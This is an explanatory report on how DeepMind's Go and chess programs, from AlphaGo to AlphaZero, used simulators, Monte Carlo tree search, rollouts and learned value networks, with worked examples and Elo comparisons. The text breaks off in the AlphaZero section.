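# How learned networks replaced rollouts and game rules, from AlphaGo to MuZero

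## What a game program needs from a simulator

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory in London, published a description of the program in January 2016, a few months after it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without studying human games. AlphaZero (2018) extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. MuZero (2019) matched AlphaZero in all three games and also learned to play Atari video games.

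All four programs choose their moves by looking ahead, which requires some way to work out where a move leads. The first three use a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and any score. For a board game, the simulator is just the rules written as code. MuZero's search uses a learned network instead of this code. People therefore cite the case when asking whether a system that depends on an external simulator can learn to do without it. The answer matters beyond Go because few activities come with exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, names robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as fields where lookahead planning could not be applied directly because it needed known rules or an accurate simulator.

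### The rules as a program

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the AlphaGo paper, sets out what such a simulator contains. A state *s* consists of a position and whose turn it is. Each state has a set of legal actions. A transition function *f(s, a)* gives the state that follows move *a*, and a reward function gives the score. The general definition allows for chance, such as dice rolls, but Go has none, so the same move in the same position always leads to the same next position. One player's gain is the other's loss, and every reward is zero until the game ends.

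In Go, as AlphaGo Zero plays it, the parts come to this:

| Part of the simulator | What it returns | In Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | every move that the rules allow | the empty points, less those that the rules forbid (a repeat of an earlier position, for instance), plus the option to pass |
| Next position | the position after a given move | the board with the new stone added and any captured stones removed, and the other player to move |
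| End of the game | whether play is over | yes, after two passes in a row or after 722 moves |
| Score | the result of a finished game | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists everything about Go that DeepMind gave the program. The list includes a limit of 722 moves per game, twice the number of points on the board. DeepMind also had to choose a scoring convention. Human conventions leave the result unclear if play stops before the players have settled their borders, which happens often in training. DeepMind therefore used a stricter convention, Tromp-Taylor scoring, during search and training, and Chinese rules for the matches.

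The simulator gives the program every legal move and the exact result of a finished game, but no information about which moves are good or who is ahead halfway through. Earlier Go programs excluded moves that fill in the player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are usually ruinous. AlphaGo Zero's simulator lists them with the other legal moves.

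Programs with the same parts have come back into use with language models. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in plain words, along with records of a few games played at random, and had it write the simulator in Python. They checked the code against each transition in the recorded games and had the model fix any failures. A search program then used the finished code to choose moves. They tested this combination on ten games, four of them invented for the purpose. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly.

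*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) specifies nearly the same interface, down to function names such as `get_legal_actions`, `apply_action` and `get_rewards`. A small test in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows how much a simulator and search can add. At Connect Four, search using a simulator that a language model had coded beat the same model playing unaided by 29 games to 1. Connect Four is a small and familiar game, so the margin is weak evidence about harder settings, but the AlphaGo case is supposed to bear on this kind of dependence on a simulator and search.

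### Policies, values and the size of Go

A policy gives the probability of playing each legal move in a position. A value function gives the expected outcome from a position if both players follow a stated policy from there on. Value therefore depends on who is playing. For example, a position can be a win between experts but even between beginners.

One value function is special, the one for perfect play. Silver and colleagues write it as a recursion:

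*v\*(s)* = the final score, if the game has ended at *s*;
*v\*(s)* = the largest value of −*v\*(f(s, a))* over all legal moves *a*, otherwise.

The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moved into it. Those two lines use all four parts of the simulator and nothing else. Anyone with the rules and unlimited time could play perfect Go without any learning.

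Checking every possible sequence of play would take too long. A game with *b* legal moves a turn, lasting *d* turns, has roughly *b* to the power *d* possible sequences. That is around 10^123 for chess, with *b* about 35 and *d* about 80, and around 10^360 for Go, with about 250 moves a turn and 150 turns. A machine that checked a billion sequences a second for a billion years would check fewer than 10^26. Neither game can be searched completely, but chess programs had long stopped the search early and scored the position with a hand-written formula that counted pieces and so on. Nobody had found such a formula that worked well for Go.

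A program can shrink the tree in two ways. It can cut the depth by stopping after a few moves and estimating the value of the position, or cut the breadth by considering only the moves to which a good policy gives a high probability. Reducing the choices at each turn from 250 to five cuts the number of four-move sequences from about 3.9 billion to 625. AlphaGo used neural networks for both jobs. Given a position, its policy network returns a probability for each move, and its value network predicts the outcome in one pass. AlphaGo had separate networks for the two, while from AlphaGo Zero onwards a single network gives both outputs.

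### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), already the basis of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, joins the networks to the rules. It gradually builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, and mostly explores moves that look good or that it has hardly tried. In each step, called a simulation, it descends through the tree from the current position to a new leaf, then updates the statistics along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds per move.

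The tree stores three numbers for each move. *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, *Q* is the average value from those simulations, and *P* is the probability that the policy network initially gave the move.

A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the position on the real board, the program picks the move with the best combination of the three numbers, goes to the resulting position, and picks again. The search first uses the game's rules here, because the simulator has to supply the position each move leads to. Selection stops when the program reaches a position it has not yet explored.

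Expansion adds that position to the tree. The program calls the rules to find out whether the game has ended there and, if it has not, to list the legal moves. The policy network supplies *P* for each of them, and the program throws away any probability that the network has put on an illegal move. (AlphaGo waited until a move had collected a certain number of visits before it added the position; AlphaGo Zero expands every leaf at once.)

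The program then evaluates the leaf by assigning it a number. If the game has ended, the rules determine that number exactly. If not, the value network estimates the outcome. AlphaGo mixed that estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast playout from the leaf to the end of the game that uses the rules at every move.

Backup then carries the value up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its *Q* becomes the average value over all the simulations that have passed through it. The sign or scale of the value is reversed at each level to match the player whose turn it is. This step is only arithmetic and doesn't need the game's rules. When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move. Early in a training game, it may instead pick a move at random, with probability proportional to visits, so that training covers more varied positions.

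Apart from rollouts, the search needs the rules to determine the next position, the legal moves, and when the game ends and with what score. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the same list when they describe what MuZero had to replace. The search also needs to return to an earlier position after trying a move so that it can try another. It does this hundreds of times, which no player can do on a real board.

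The formula for selection is short. At each position the program chooses the move with the highest

*Q + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N_move)*

where *N_parent* is the number of visits to all the moves in that position together, *N_move* is the number for the move in question, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. *Q* rewards moves that have done well so far. The rest is a bonus, large for moves that the policy network favours and smaller with every visit.

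In this example, a position has ten visits and two moves, and *c* is 1.25, the value Schrittwieser and colleagues use. In their formula, *c* rises slowly with the number of visits, but at ten visits the difference is under 0.001. *Q* runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

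The search picks B, despite its lower probability and lower average, because B has had only three visits. Suppose the new leaf below B returns 0.7. B's average rises to (3 × 0.50 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.55, the same as A's. On the next simulation B scores 0.88 against A's 0.86, so the search picks B again. If the leaf had returned 0.4, B's average would have dropped to 0.475 and its score to 0.81, and the search would have gone back to A.

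The bonus shrinks with more visits. Once the position has had 800 visits, 400 of them to B, B's bonus is down to about 0.035 and its score depends almost entirely on its record. The search can therefore override a policy network that was wrong about a move. As the number of simulations grows without limit, MCTS with a rule of this type converges on perfect play, but only for the game that the simulator implements. If the code handled captures incorrectly, more search would improve play under those incorrect rules.

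The formula contains nothing specific to Go, and it works the same way whether code produced the next position or a network predicted it.

In this report, "rollout" always means a fast playout to the end of the game. Some papers use the word for what this report calls a simulation. In older programs each simulation ended in a rollout, so the two counts were the same and mixing up the terms did little harm. But AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move and no rollouts.

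### Self-play and Elo ratings

The networks in these programs learn largely from self-play, in which the program plays games against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes the simplest form of this loop. The program plays a game, searching before each move, and the rules score the final position as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network so that its value output moves towards that score and its policy output moves towards the moves that the search preferred. The improved network plays the next games.

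Outside the search, the simulator also runs the games that produce the training data. It scores each finished game, which provides the only outside information about who won. AlphaGo Zero's first training run used 4.9 million games. At 1,600 simulations a move, and assuming 150 moves a game, that is about a trillion simulations. Nearly all of them called the rules at least once, so a slow simulator would have made the method impractical.

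The papers compare the resulting programs using Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength that began in chess. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A lead of *D* points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give 62%, but its caption gives 75%.) A 230-point lead means winning about 79%, which Silver and colleagues equate to roughly one amateur rank on KGS, an online Go server. Small rating gaps can look dramatic as match scores. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on an early match between AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish, points out that a 64–36 result is a gap of only about 100 Elo points.

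The ratings can be misleading. Programs that have played mostly against related programs get inflated ratings, so DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, the Korean champion whom a later version of AlphaGo beat in March 2016, to tie AlphaGo Zero's rating scale to human strength. Frequent draws compress the scale in chess, so a rating gap in chess is not directly comparable to the same gap in Go. Ratings also depend on thinking time, which was five seconds a move in DeepMind's main Go tournaments, so the same network can have quite different ratings depending on how much it searches.

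## How AlphaGo scored positions with rollouts and a value network

AlphaGo scored each leaf of its search tree with both a value network and a rollout, and averaged the two results. Game programmers had used rollouts since the early 1990s.

### From backgammon to Go

The word "rollout" comes from backgammon, where it means playing a position to the end many times with fresh dice to find out how good it is. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, had a program roll out every legal move on each turn and choose the one that led to the most wins. A learned value function picked the moves for both sides during the rollouts. With rollouts, the program won 75% of its games against the same value function playing without them.

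Tesauro and Galperin (1996) tested the method on players of very different strengths in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. Their benchmark opponent was TD-Gammon, a neural-network program that played at an advanced level. One simple network, about as good as a poor intermediate player, lost to TD-Gammon by an average of 0.52 points a game. When the same network chose its moves by rollouts, it lost by only 0.01.

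This took so much computing that Tesauro and Galperin used IBM supercomputers. A typical backgammon decision has about 20 legal moves, and the candidates often differ by only 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more rollouts each. Even if the program drops hopeless moves early, the underlying player has to make about a million moves for one decision.

Larger networks were at least 100 times slower, which ruled out full rollouts during a game, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped each rollout after seven or eleven steps and used the network's own estimate of the resulting position. These truncated rollouts ran at least ten times faster than full ones, partly because a few dice rolls add less randomness than a whole game. They still cut TD-Gammon's average loss per move from 0.0120 points to 0.0018. Tesauro and Galperin were somewhat suspicious of that figure because rollouts by the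 same network had supplied the correct answers for the test. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues name truncated rollouts as the basis for AlphaGo's use of a value network.

Go has no dice, so every rollout from a given position would be the same game if both sides followed a policy with no randomness. Go programs therefore choose rollout moves at random, usually favoring moves that look sensible. Brügmann wrote the first such program in 1993, but nobody took it seriously, according to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*. A group in Paris returned to the idea in 2000, and such programs reached weak amateur level.

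Rollouts appealed to Go programmers because nothing else worked well for scoring positions. Rémi Coulom explains why in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). A chess program can search until no captures are pending and then count the pieces, but most Go positions are unsettled even when no capture is available. The problem remains even on a 9 × 9 board, where Go has fewer legal positions than chess. A rollout avoids this problem by playing on until the game is over.

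Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, combined rollouts with a search tree in an early form of MCTS. Some earlier programs had saved time by permanently discarding moves with poor early results. That is risky in Go, because a move can look bad until the search finds the right follow-up. Crazy Stone kept every move as an option but gave most of the rollouts to the promising ones, and stored the results in a tree that grew during the search.

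The program won a six-round online tournament, which Coulom attributed largely to luck. In 100-game matches against GNU Go, a program of the older type, it won 25% of games at four minutes per game and 36% at sixteen. It usually lost to tactics that were too deep for it, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board through a long series of forced moves.

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári supplied the theory in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. Their algorithm, UCT, treats choosing a move at each position in the tree like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Like AlphaGo's search, it adds an exploration bonus to each move's average result. They proved that the expected error of the estimate at the root shrinks roughly as log(*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of simulations. In tests on artificial games, the error rate of rollouts without a tree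 levelled off while still significant, whereas UCT converged on the right move.

### Noise and bias

A score from rollouts can be wrong in two ways, the first of which is sampling noise. In an even position scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a single rollout has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of *N* rollouts has a standard error of 1/√*N*, or 0.1 for 100 rollouts and 0.01 for 10,000. More rollouts always reduce this error, but each extra decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as much computing.

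The other error is bias, which more rollouts don't reduce. The average converges on the expected result of games between two players who both use the rollout policy, and that policy may play poorly. Suppose Black is winning as long as he answers a threat at one particular point, as any competent player would. If the rollout policy finds the answer only 30% of the time and Black loses otherwise, the average converges on 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. After 10,000 rollouts, the score will be close to −0.4, which wrongly favors White.

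Galperin had already warned that rollouts improve a value function only if it isn't flawed in a consistent way that makes it overlook some important strategy. One standard example in Go is *seki*, a standoff in which neither player can attack the other's stones without losing their own. Random moves tend to break the standoff, so rollouts often end with the capture of stones that should have survived. Huang and Müller tested ten leading Go programs on such positions in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013). A few of the best programs handled most of the positions correctly in their rollouts, but the positions were hard to solve through tree search alone.

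A stronger rollout policy can make the search worse. *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* (Silver and Tesauro, 2009) explains that a strong policy keeps its mistakes small, but a rollout score depends more on balance, which means that the two sides' mistakes cancel out on average, even if they are large.

An artificial game of 100 alternating moves illustrates this. In one version, one player's mistakes lose an average of 0.1 points a move and the other's lose 0.2, so the difference adds up to about five points in the stronger player's favour. In the other version, both players lose 0.5 points a move. They play much worse, but their errors cancel, and the estimate is far more accurate.

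Silver and Tesauro then trained several rollout policies for Go on very small boards. These are the Elo ratings on a 6 × 6 board:

| Rollout policy | Playing on its own | Used for rollouts in a simple search |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 970 |
| Trained to win, 20,000 games | 531 | 1104 |
| Trained to win, 100,000 games | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 658 | 1301 |

Longer training to win made the policy 319 points stronger on its own but made the search 81 points weaker. The policy trained for balance was weaker on its own than the best of the others, but it produced by far the strongest search. Training for balance needs good estimates of who is winning, which Silver and Tesauro got from deep searches by another program. Gelly and Silver had similarly found in 2007 that, on a 9 × 9 board, a learned policy made worse rollouts than a weaker handcrafted one.

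### AlphaGo's rollout policy

DeepMind kept AlphaGo's rollouts simple and fast. For each candidate move, the rollout policy checks the 3 × 3 area around the point and a diamond of 12 points around the opponent's last move, plus a few handwritten features, such as whether the move saves stones from capture. There are about 110,000 patterns, each with a weight. A move's score is the sum of the weights of the patterns it matches, and the scores determine how likely the policy is to play each move. DeepMind set the weights using 8 million positions from human games on Tygem, an online Go server.

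The rollout policy predicts an expert's move 24.2% of the time and takes 2 microseconds to pick one. The policy network that AlphaGo used in its matches got 55.4% and took 4.8 milliseconds. A larger network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board got 57.0% but took 55 milliseconds. Silver and colleagues report 57.0% and 3 milliseconds (1,500 times as long as the rollout policy takes) for the policy network, but those two figures come from different set-ups.

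Speed matters because a rollout may need hundreds of moves. At 2 microseconds a move, a 300-move rollout takes 0.6 milliseconds. The same rollout would take 0.9 seconds with the policy network, at 3 milliseconds a move, and a hundred such rollouts would take a minute and a half.

AlphaGo also improved its rollouts during the search. As each simulation descended the tree, the program stored the most probable move at each step, along with the local pattern of stones. If the same pattern came up later in a rollout, the program usually played the stored move. Rollouts could therefore include good moves that the policy network and the search had found but the rollout policy would have missed.

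### The value network

A value network scores a position without playing it out. DeepMind first trained one on positions from human games on the KGS server, using the final result of each game. It did badly on new positions because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same result, so the network could memorise each game and its result. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and result) was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

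DeepMind solved this by using only one position per game, which required far more games than human players had recorded. It generated the games by self-play, starting with a policy network trained on human moves and improving the network through play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

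Each training game had three parts:

1. The original policy network played the opening, up to a randomly chosen move.
2. The program then made one legal move completely at random.
3. The improved network played both sides from there to the end, and the rules scored the result.

The value network learned to predict each game's final result from the position just after the random move. The first two parts of each game made these positions more varied. The improved network played all of the third part, so the result was a fair sample of how the game would end between two players of its strength. With 30 million such positions, the error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions, so the value network had almost stopped memorising results.

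The third part of each game is a rollout, played by a policy that is far too slow to use for rollouts during a match. DeepMind ran these rollouts in advance, one per position, and trained a network to predict their outcomes. The network still depended on simulated play for its training, but it could then predict outcomes for positions that nobody had played out.

Silver and colleagues compared one pass of the value network with the average of 100 rollouts, using positions from expert games. The value network was consistently more accurate than rollouts played by the fast rollout policy. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the improved policy network and used 15,000 times less computation. That factor is presumably the number of network evaluations in 100 rollouts of about 150 moves each.

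The network's input included the board position as well as facts that handwritten code had computed from the rules, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder would work. Ladders were among the tactics that had made Crazy Stone lose its games.

### Mixing the two scores

When a simulation reaches a leaf, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate *v* with the result *z* of a single rollout:

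*V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z*

The constant *λ* sets the weight of the rollout, and AlphaGo used 0.5. Suppose the value network returns 0.30, a moderate advantage, and the rollout ends in a loss, so *z* is −1. The leaf's score is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. If the rollout had ended in a win, the score would have been 0.65. Because the result of one rollout can change the score by a full point, the program relies on averaging over many simulations for a useful estimate.

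AlphaGo keeps separate averages for the two kinds of score because ordinary processors (CPUs) run the rollouts and graphics processors (GPUs) run the networks, so the results arrive at different times. A move's value *Q* is the sum of the two averages, each weighted by one half. If the value network's scores below a move average 0.30, and 40 of 100 rollouts were wins, the rollout average is −0.20 and *Q* is 0.05. The rollout average has a standard error of about 0.1, which contributes about 0.05 to the error in *Q* after weighting.

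AlphaGo used both rollouts and the value network in its match against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, on 5–9 October 2015. The program ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and Fan Hui chose the time limits. AlphaGo won all five formal games, one by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. The two also played five informal games with only 30-second periods for thinking, and Fan Hui won two. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

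### What each part was worth

To find out what the parts contributed, DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and had five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network got their move probabilities from a pattern-based policy similar to the one used in rollouts.

| Source of move probabilities | Source of position scores | GPUs for policy / value | Elo |
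|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2 / 6 | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts only | 8 / 0 | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2 / 6 | 2177 |
| Patterns | Value network and rollouts | 0 / 8 | 2077 |
| Patterns | Value network only | 0 / 8 | 1655 |
| Policy network | None (no search) | none listed | 1517 |
| Patterns | Rollouts only | 0 / 0 | 1457 |

Even without rollouts, AlphaGo with both networks was stronger than any earlier program. The best of those, a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929. But removing the rollouts lowered the full program's rating by 713 points, compared with 474 for removing the value network. The value network had done better than rollouts on expert games, yet it produced a weaker player when used alone with the policy network. In the versions without the policy network, the value network alone was rated 198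 points higher than rollouts alone.

The ratings probably overstate the advantage of rollouts. A gap of 239 points implies winning about 80% of games, but when the two versions with the policy network played each other, the rollouts-only version won 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 69%. That corresponds to a gap of about 80 points. Results against other programs helped to widen the rating gap. In Silver and colleagues' cross-table, the rollouts-only version beat Crazy Stone in 98% of games, while the value-only version did so in 74%. When Crazy Stone was given four free moves, the figures were 53% and 12%. Still, the direct result also favours rollouts, which there was no reason to expect from the accuracy test.

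### Why the more accurate evaluator played worse

Silver and colleagues say the mixture works well because the two evaluators are complementary. The value network approximates the outcomes of games between strong players, while rollouts give the exact outcomes of games between weak ones. The two should therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel when averaged. If their errors are equal in size and have correlation *ρ*, the average has (1 + *ρ*)/2 times the squared error of either one, so averaging halves the squared error when the errors are uncorrelated and doesn't change it when they are identical.

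This explains the first row of the table but not why rollouts alone beat the value network alone. Silver and colleagues don't discuss that result separately, so the following explanation is an inference from their numbers.

Speed is one likely reason. The rollout policy could finish about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread from an empty board, so AlphaGo's 40 search threads could complete some 200,000 in five seconds. If the value network took about as long as the policy network, which has a similar design, six GPUs could evaluate only about 6,000 positions in that time. The accuracy test compared one network evaluation with 100 rollouts, without accounting for how many of each a search could complete in the same time. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because the value network was also slow in the versions without the policy network, and it still beat rollouts in those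 versions.

The policy network may have helped rollouts more than it helped the value network. A rollout's accuracy depends on the quality of its moves. When a good policy network guides the tree search, the first several moves after the current position are strong, and the stored moves carry some of that quality into the rollout itself. Both effects reduce the bias that makes rollouts unreliable. The value network had less room to improve because it had already learned from games between strong players. This would fit the ratings, since adding the policy network raised the rollouts-only version by 959 points and the value-only version by 522.

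The rollouts-only version also had more GPUs for its policy network, eight compared with two in the value-only version. This probably mattered less, because the full program also had only two for its policy network and was by far the strongest.

Finally, the accuracy test may have measured the wrong thing. It used positions from expert games, but a search spends much of its time on positions that follow bad moves, such as leaving a group to die or ignoring an obvious threat. A search also has to rank the moves available in one position. An evaluator that scores them all 0.2 too high will still pick the best one, while an evaluator with a smaller average error can get the order wrong. The tournament can't separate these explanations because no version changed only the number of evaluations, only the quality of the rollouts or only the training of the value network.

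## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did without rollouts

AlphaGo Zero scores each leaf of its search tree with one pass of a neural network and runs no rollouts. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the version with rollouts that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The score doesn't isolate the effect of removing rollouts, because DeepMind changed much else at the same time. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, took no handwritten features as input, and had a deeper network that produces move probabilities and values together.

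### The training loop

The network takes as input the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour to move. It returns a probability *p* for each move and a value *v* between −1 and +1. Training starts from random weights, so play in the first games is random.

The best network so far plays batches of 25,000 games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search computes its own move probabilities, *π*, from each move's share of the visits. The program draws only the first 30 moves of a game at random from *π*. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives very low probabilities. For every turn, the program stores the position, *π* and the final result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 otherwise.

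Meanwhile, a training process samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce this loss:

*l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²*

The first term measures how far the predicted value is from the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last is a small penalty on large weights (*c* = 0.0001), which makes the network less likely to memorise its data.

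Suppose that early in a game, 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went through move A and 400 through move B, so *π* is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If the network had given the two moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the second term is −(0.75 × ln 0.4 + 0.25 × ln 0.6) = 0.81. Its minimum would be 0.56, reached if the network also gave 0.75 and 0.25. If the network had predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

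After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that one for generating games.

This loss trains the network to imitate its own search, which helps only if the search plays better than the network. According to Silver and colleagues, it usually plays much better. The network produces its probabilities by evaluating the position once, while the search follows likely moves several turns ahead and shifts its visits away from moves that turn out badly. Training copies these corrections into the network. The next search then starts from better probabilities and values, so the same number of simulations can find further corrections. Researchers call this pattern policy iteration, in which a program repeatedly estimates how well its current policy does and uses the estimates to improve it. In AlphaGo Zero, the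 search improves the policy, and the results of games played with search show how good the improved policy is.

An untrained network's values are noise, so at first the only information comes from the scores of finished games, whether played or reached in the search. The network should therefore learn to predict outcomes from late positions first, and searches from earlier positions can then use those predictions.

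In its first training run, which took three days, the program played 4.9 million games and updated its network 700,000 times, using 2,048 positions each time. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind held the 100-game match under the same two-hour time limits as the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread across many machines.

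DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted 54% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-play network was also better at predicting who had won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (A sentence in the paper's text has this the other way round, but its table gives these figures.)

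### What made rollouts dispensable

Removing rollouts had lowered the 2016 program's rating by 713 Elo points, so something must have made up for their absence by 2017. The best-documented candidate is the network. DeepMind trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and put each one into AlphaGo Zero's search, which has no rollouts. Two had AlphaGo Lee's plain 12-layer design. The other two were residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to its input, making very deep networks easier to train. In each pair, one version used separate networks for policy and value, and the other used a single network for both.

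The residual design added over 600 Elo points, but the residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in their main part, so this gain reflects both changes. Combining policy and value in one network added around another 600. Silver and colleagues attribute part of this second gain to speed, since one network takes less computation than two, but they give more weight to the shared training, which pushes the network towards features useful for both tasks. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting results.

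These gains are larger than the 713 points that rollouts had added. The figures come from different tournaments and can't simply be subtracted, but they make it plausible that a better network alone could make up for removing rollouts.

The value network also had better games to learn from. The 2016 version learned from games between policy networks that played without search. AlphaGo Lee's value network had already moved to fast games that the whole program played against itself. In AlphaGo Zero's training games, both sides searched before every move, so the results were closer to those of strong play.

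Speed probably helped too. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or about 4,000 network evaluations a second, compared with perhaps 1,200 a second for the value network in the 2016 tournament.

As the network improves, mixing in rollouts helps less and can eventually make the evaluation worse, even if the rollouts are as accurate as before. Suppose the errors of the network and the rollouts are independent, and each score has half the weight, as in AlphaGo. The mixture then beats the network alone only if the rollouts' squared error is less than three times the network's. If the rollouts' squared error is nine times the network's, the mixture has 2.5 times the squared error of the network alone. Even the best possible weight for the rollouts, 10%, would reduce the squared error by only 10%, and the program would have to play a game to the end at every leaf. This calculation is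 simplified, since the errors in a real search are not independent.

The closest to a direct comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the version that beat top human professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master had the same network design, training algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and handwritten features, and its training began with human games. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858, and a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days 5,185. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against Master, which fits the 327-point gap in their ratings.

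Master played far above AlphaGo Lee's level with rollouts, and AlphaGo Zero showed that they weren't necessary for playing at that level. The difference in strength between Master and AlphaGo Zero doesn't measure how much rollouts helped, because the two programs also differed in their input features and their use of human games. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports no results for Master without rollouts or for AlphaGo Zero with them. Rollouts may still have helped Master a little, and human data or handwritten features may have held it back.

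### Self-play games as playouts

AlphaGo Zero still plays positions out to the end of the game, but only in training. Each self-play game is a playout from the empty board, with a full search choosing each move instead of the fast rollout policy. The game's result becomes a training target for every position in it. Playing such games during a match would be far too slow, so the network learns to predict their results, as the 2016 value network did.

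Unlike the final 2016 value network, AlphaGo Zero's network trains on all the positions in a game. An earlier value network trained this way had memorised game results, but fresh data probably reduces this danger. At 150 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's first run produced about 735 million positions and drew about 1.4 billion samples from them, so it used each position only about twice. The samples came from the most recent 500,000 games, a window that turned over completely every 20 batches of self-play games.

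To save computing, the program resigns many self-play games early, when the values in its search fall below a threshold. In those games, the network's estimates determine the recorded winner. DeepMind had the program play 10% of games to the end regardless, and used them to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games that the program could have won.

Early in training, though, the network's evaluations are less informative than random rollouts, which at least reach a finished position that the rules can score. Researchers at Leiden University therefore tried using rollouts to get training started. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (Wang, Preuss and Plaat, 2020) proposes the idea, and Wang's doctoral thesis, *Searching by learning* (2021), describes the experiments in detail.

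The training followed AlphaZero's method on a small scale, with 100 rounds of 50 games and 100 simulations per move. In the first five rounds, some versions replaced the network's value at each leaf with the result of a random rollout. Others mixed the network's value with the rollout result and reduced the rollout's weight each round. After that, every version used the network alone. Wang also tested RAVE, an older technique that gathers statistics faster by crediting a move whenever it occurs later in a simulation. The games were Connect Four, Othello and Gobang (five in a row), all on 6 × 6 boards. Wang trained each version eight times and had all the resulting players play each other.

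In Gobang, the versions that started with rollouts averaged about 50 Elo, compared with about −100 for the standard method. All the warm starts also helped in Connect Four. In Othello, plain rollouts made no clear difference, possibly because a game takes 32 moves to finish and 100 rollouts were too few. The version that mixed the network's value with rollouts and RAVE did best in all three games.

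The advantage remained after 95 rounds without rollouts, so better early games had a lasting effect. But each run had only 5,000 games to learn from, about a thousandth as many as AlphaGo Zero's first run. With millions of games, a program may recover from a bad start, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### Chess and shogi with the same rules code

AlphaZero tested whether the method depended on anything special about Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a first report on the program, removed several features that suited only Go or that the method could do without:

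- AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position, which is valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in one direction. AlphaZero has no such copies.
- AlphaZero predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, because chess and shogi allow draws.
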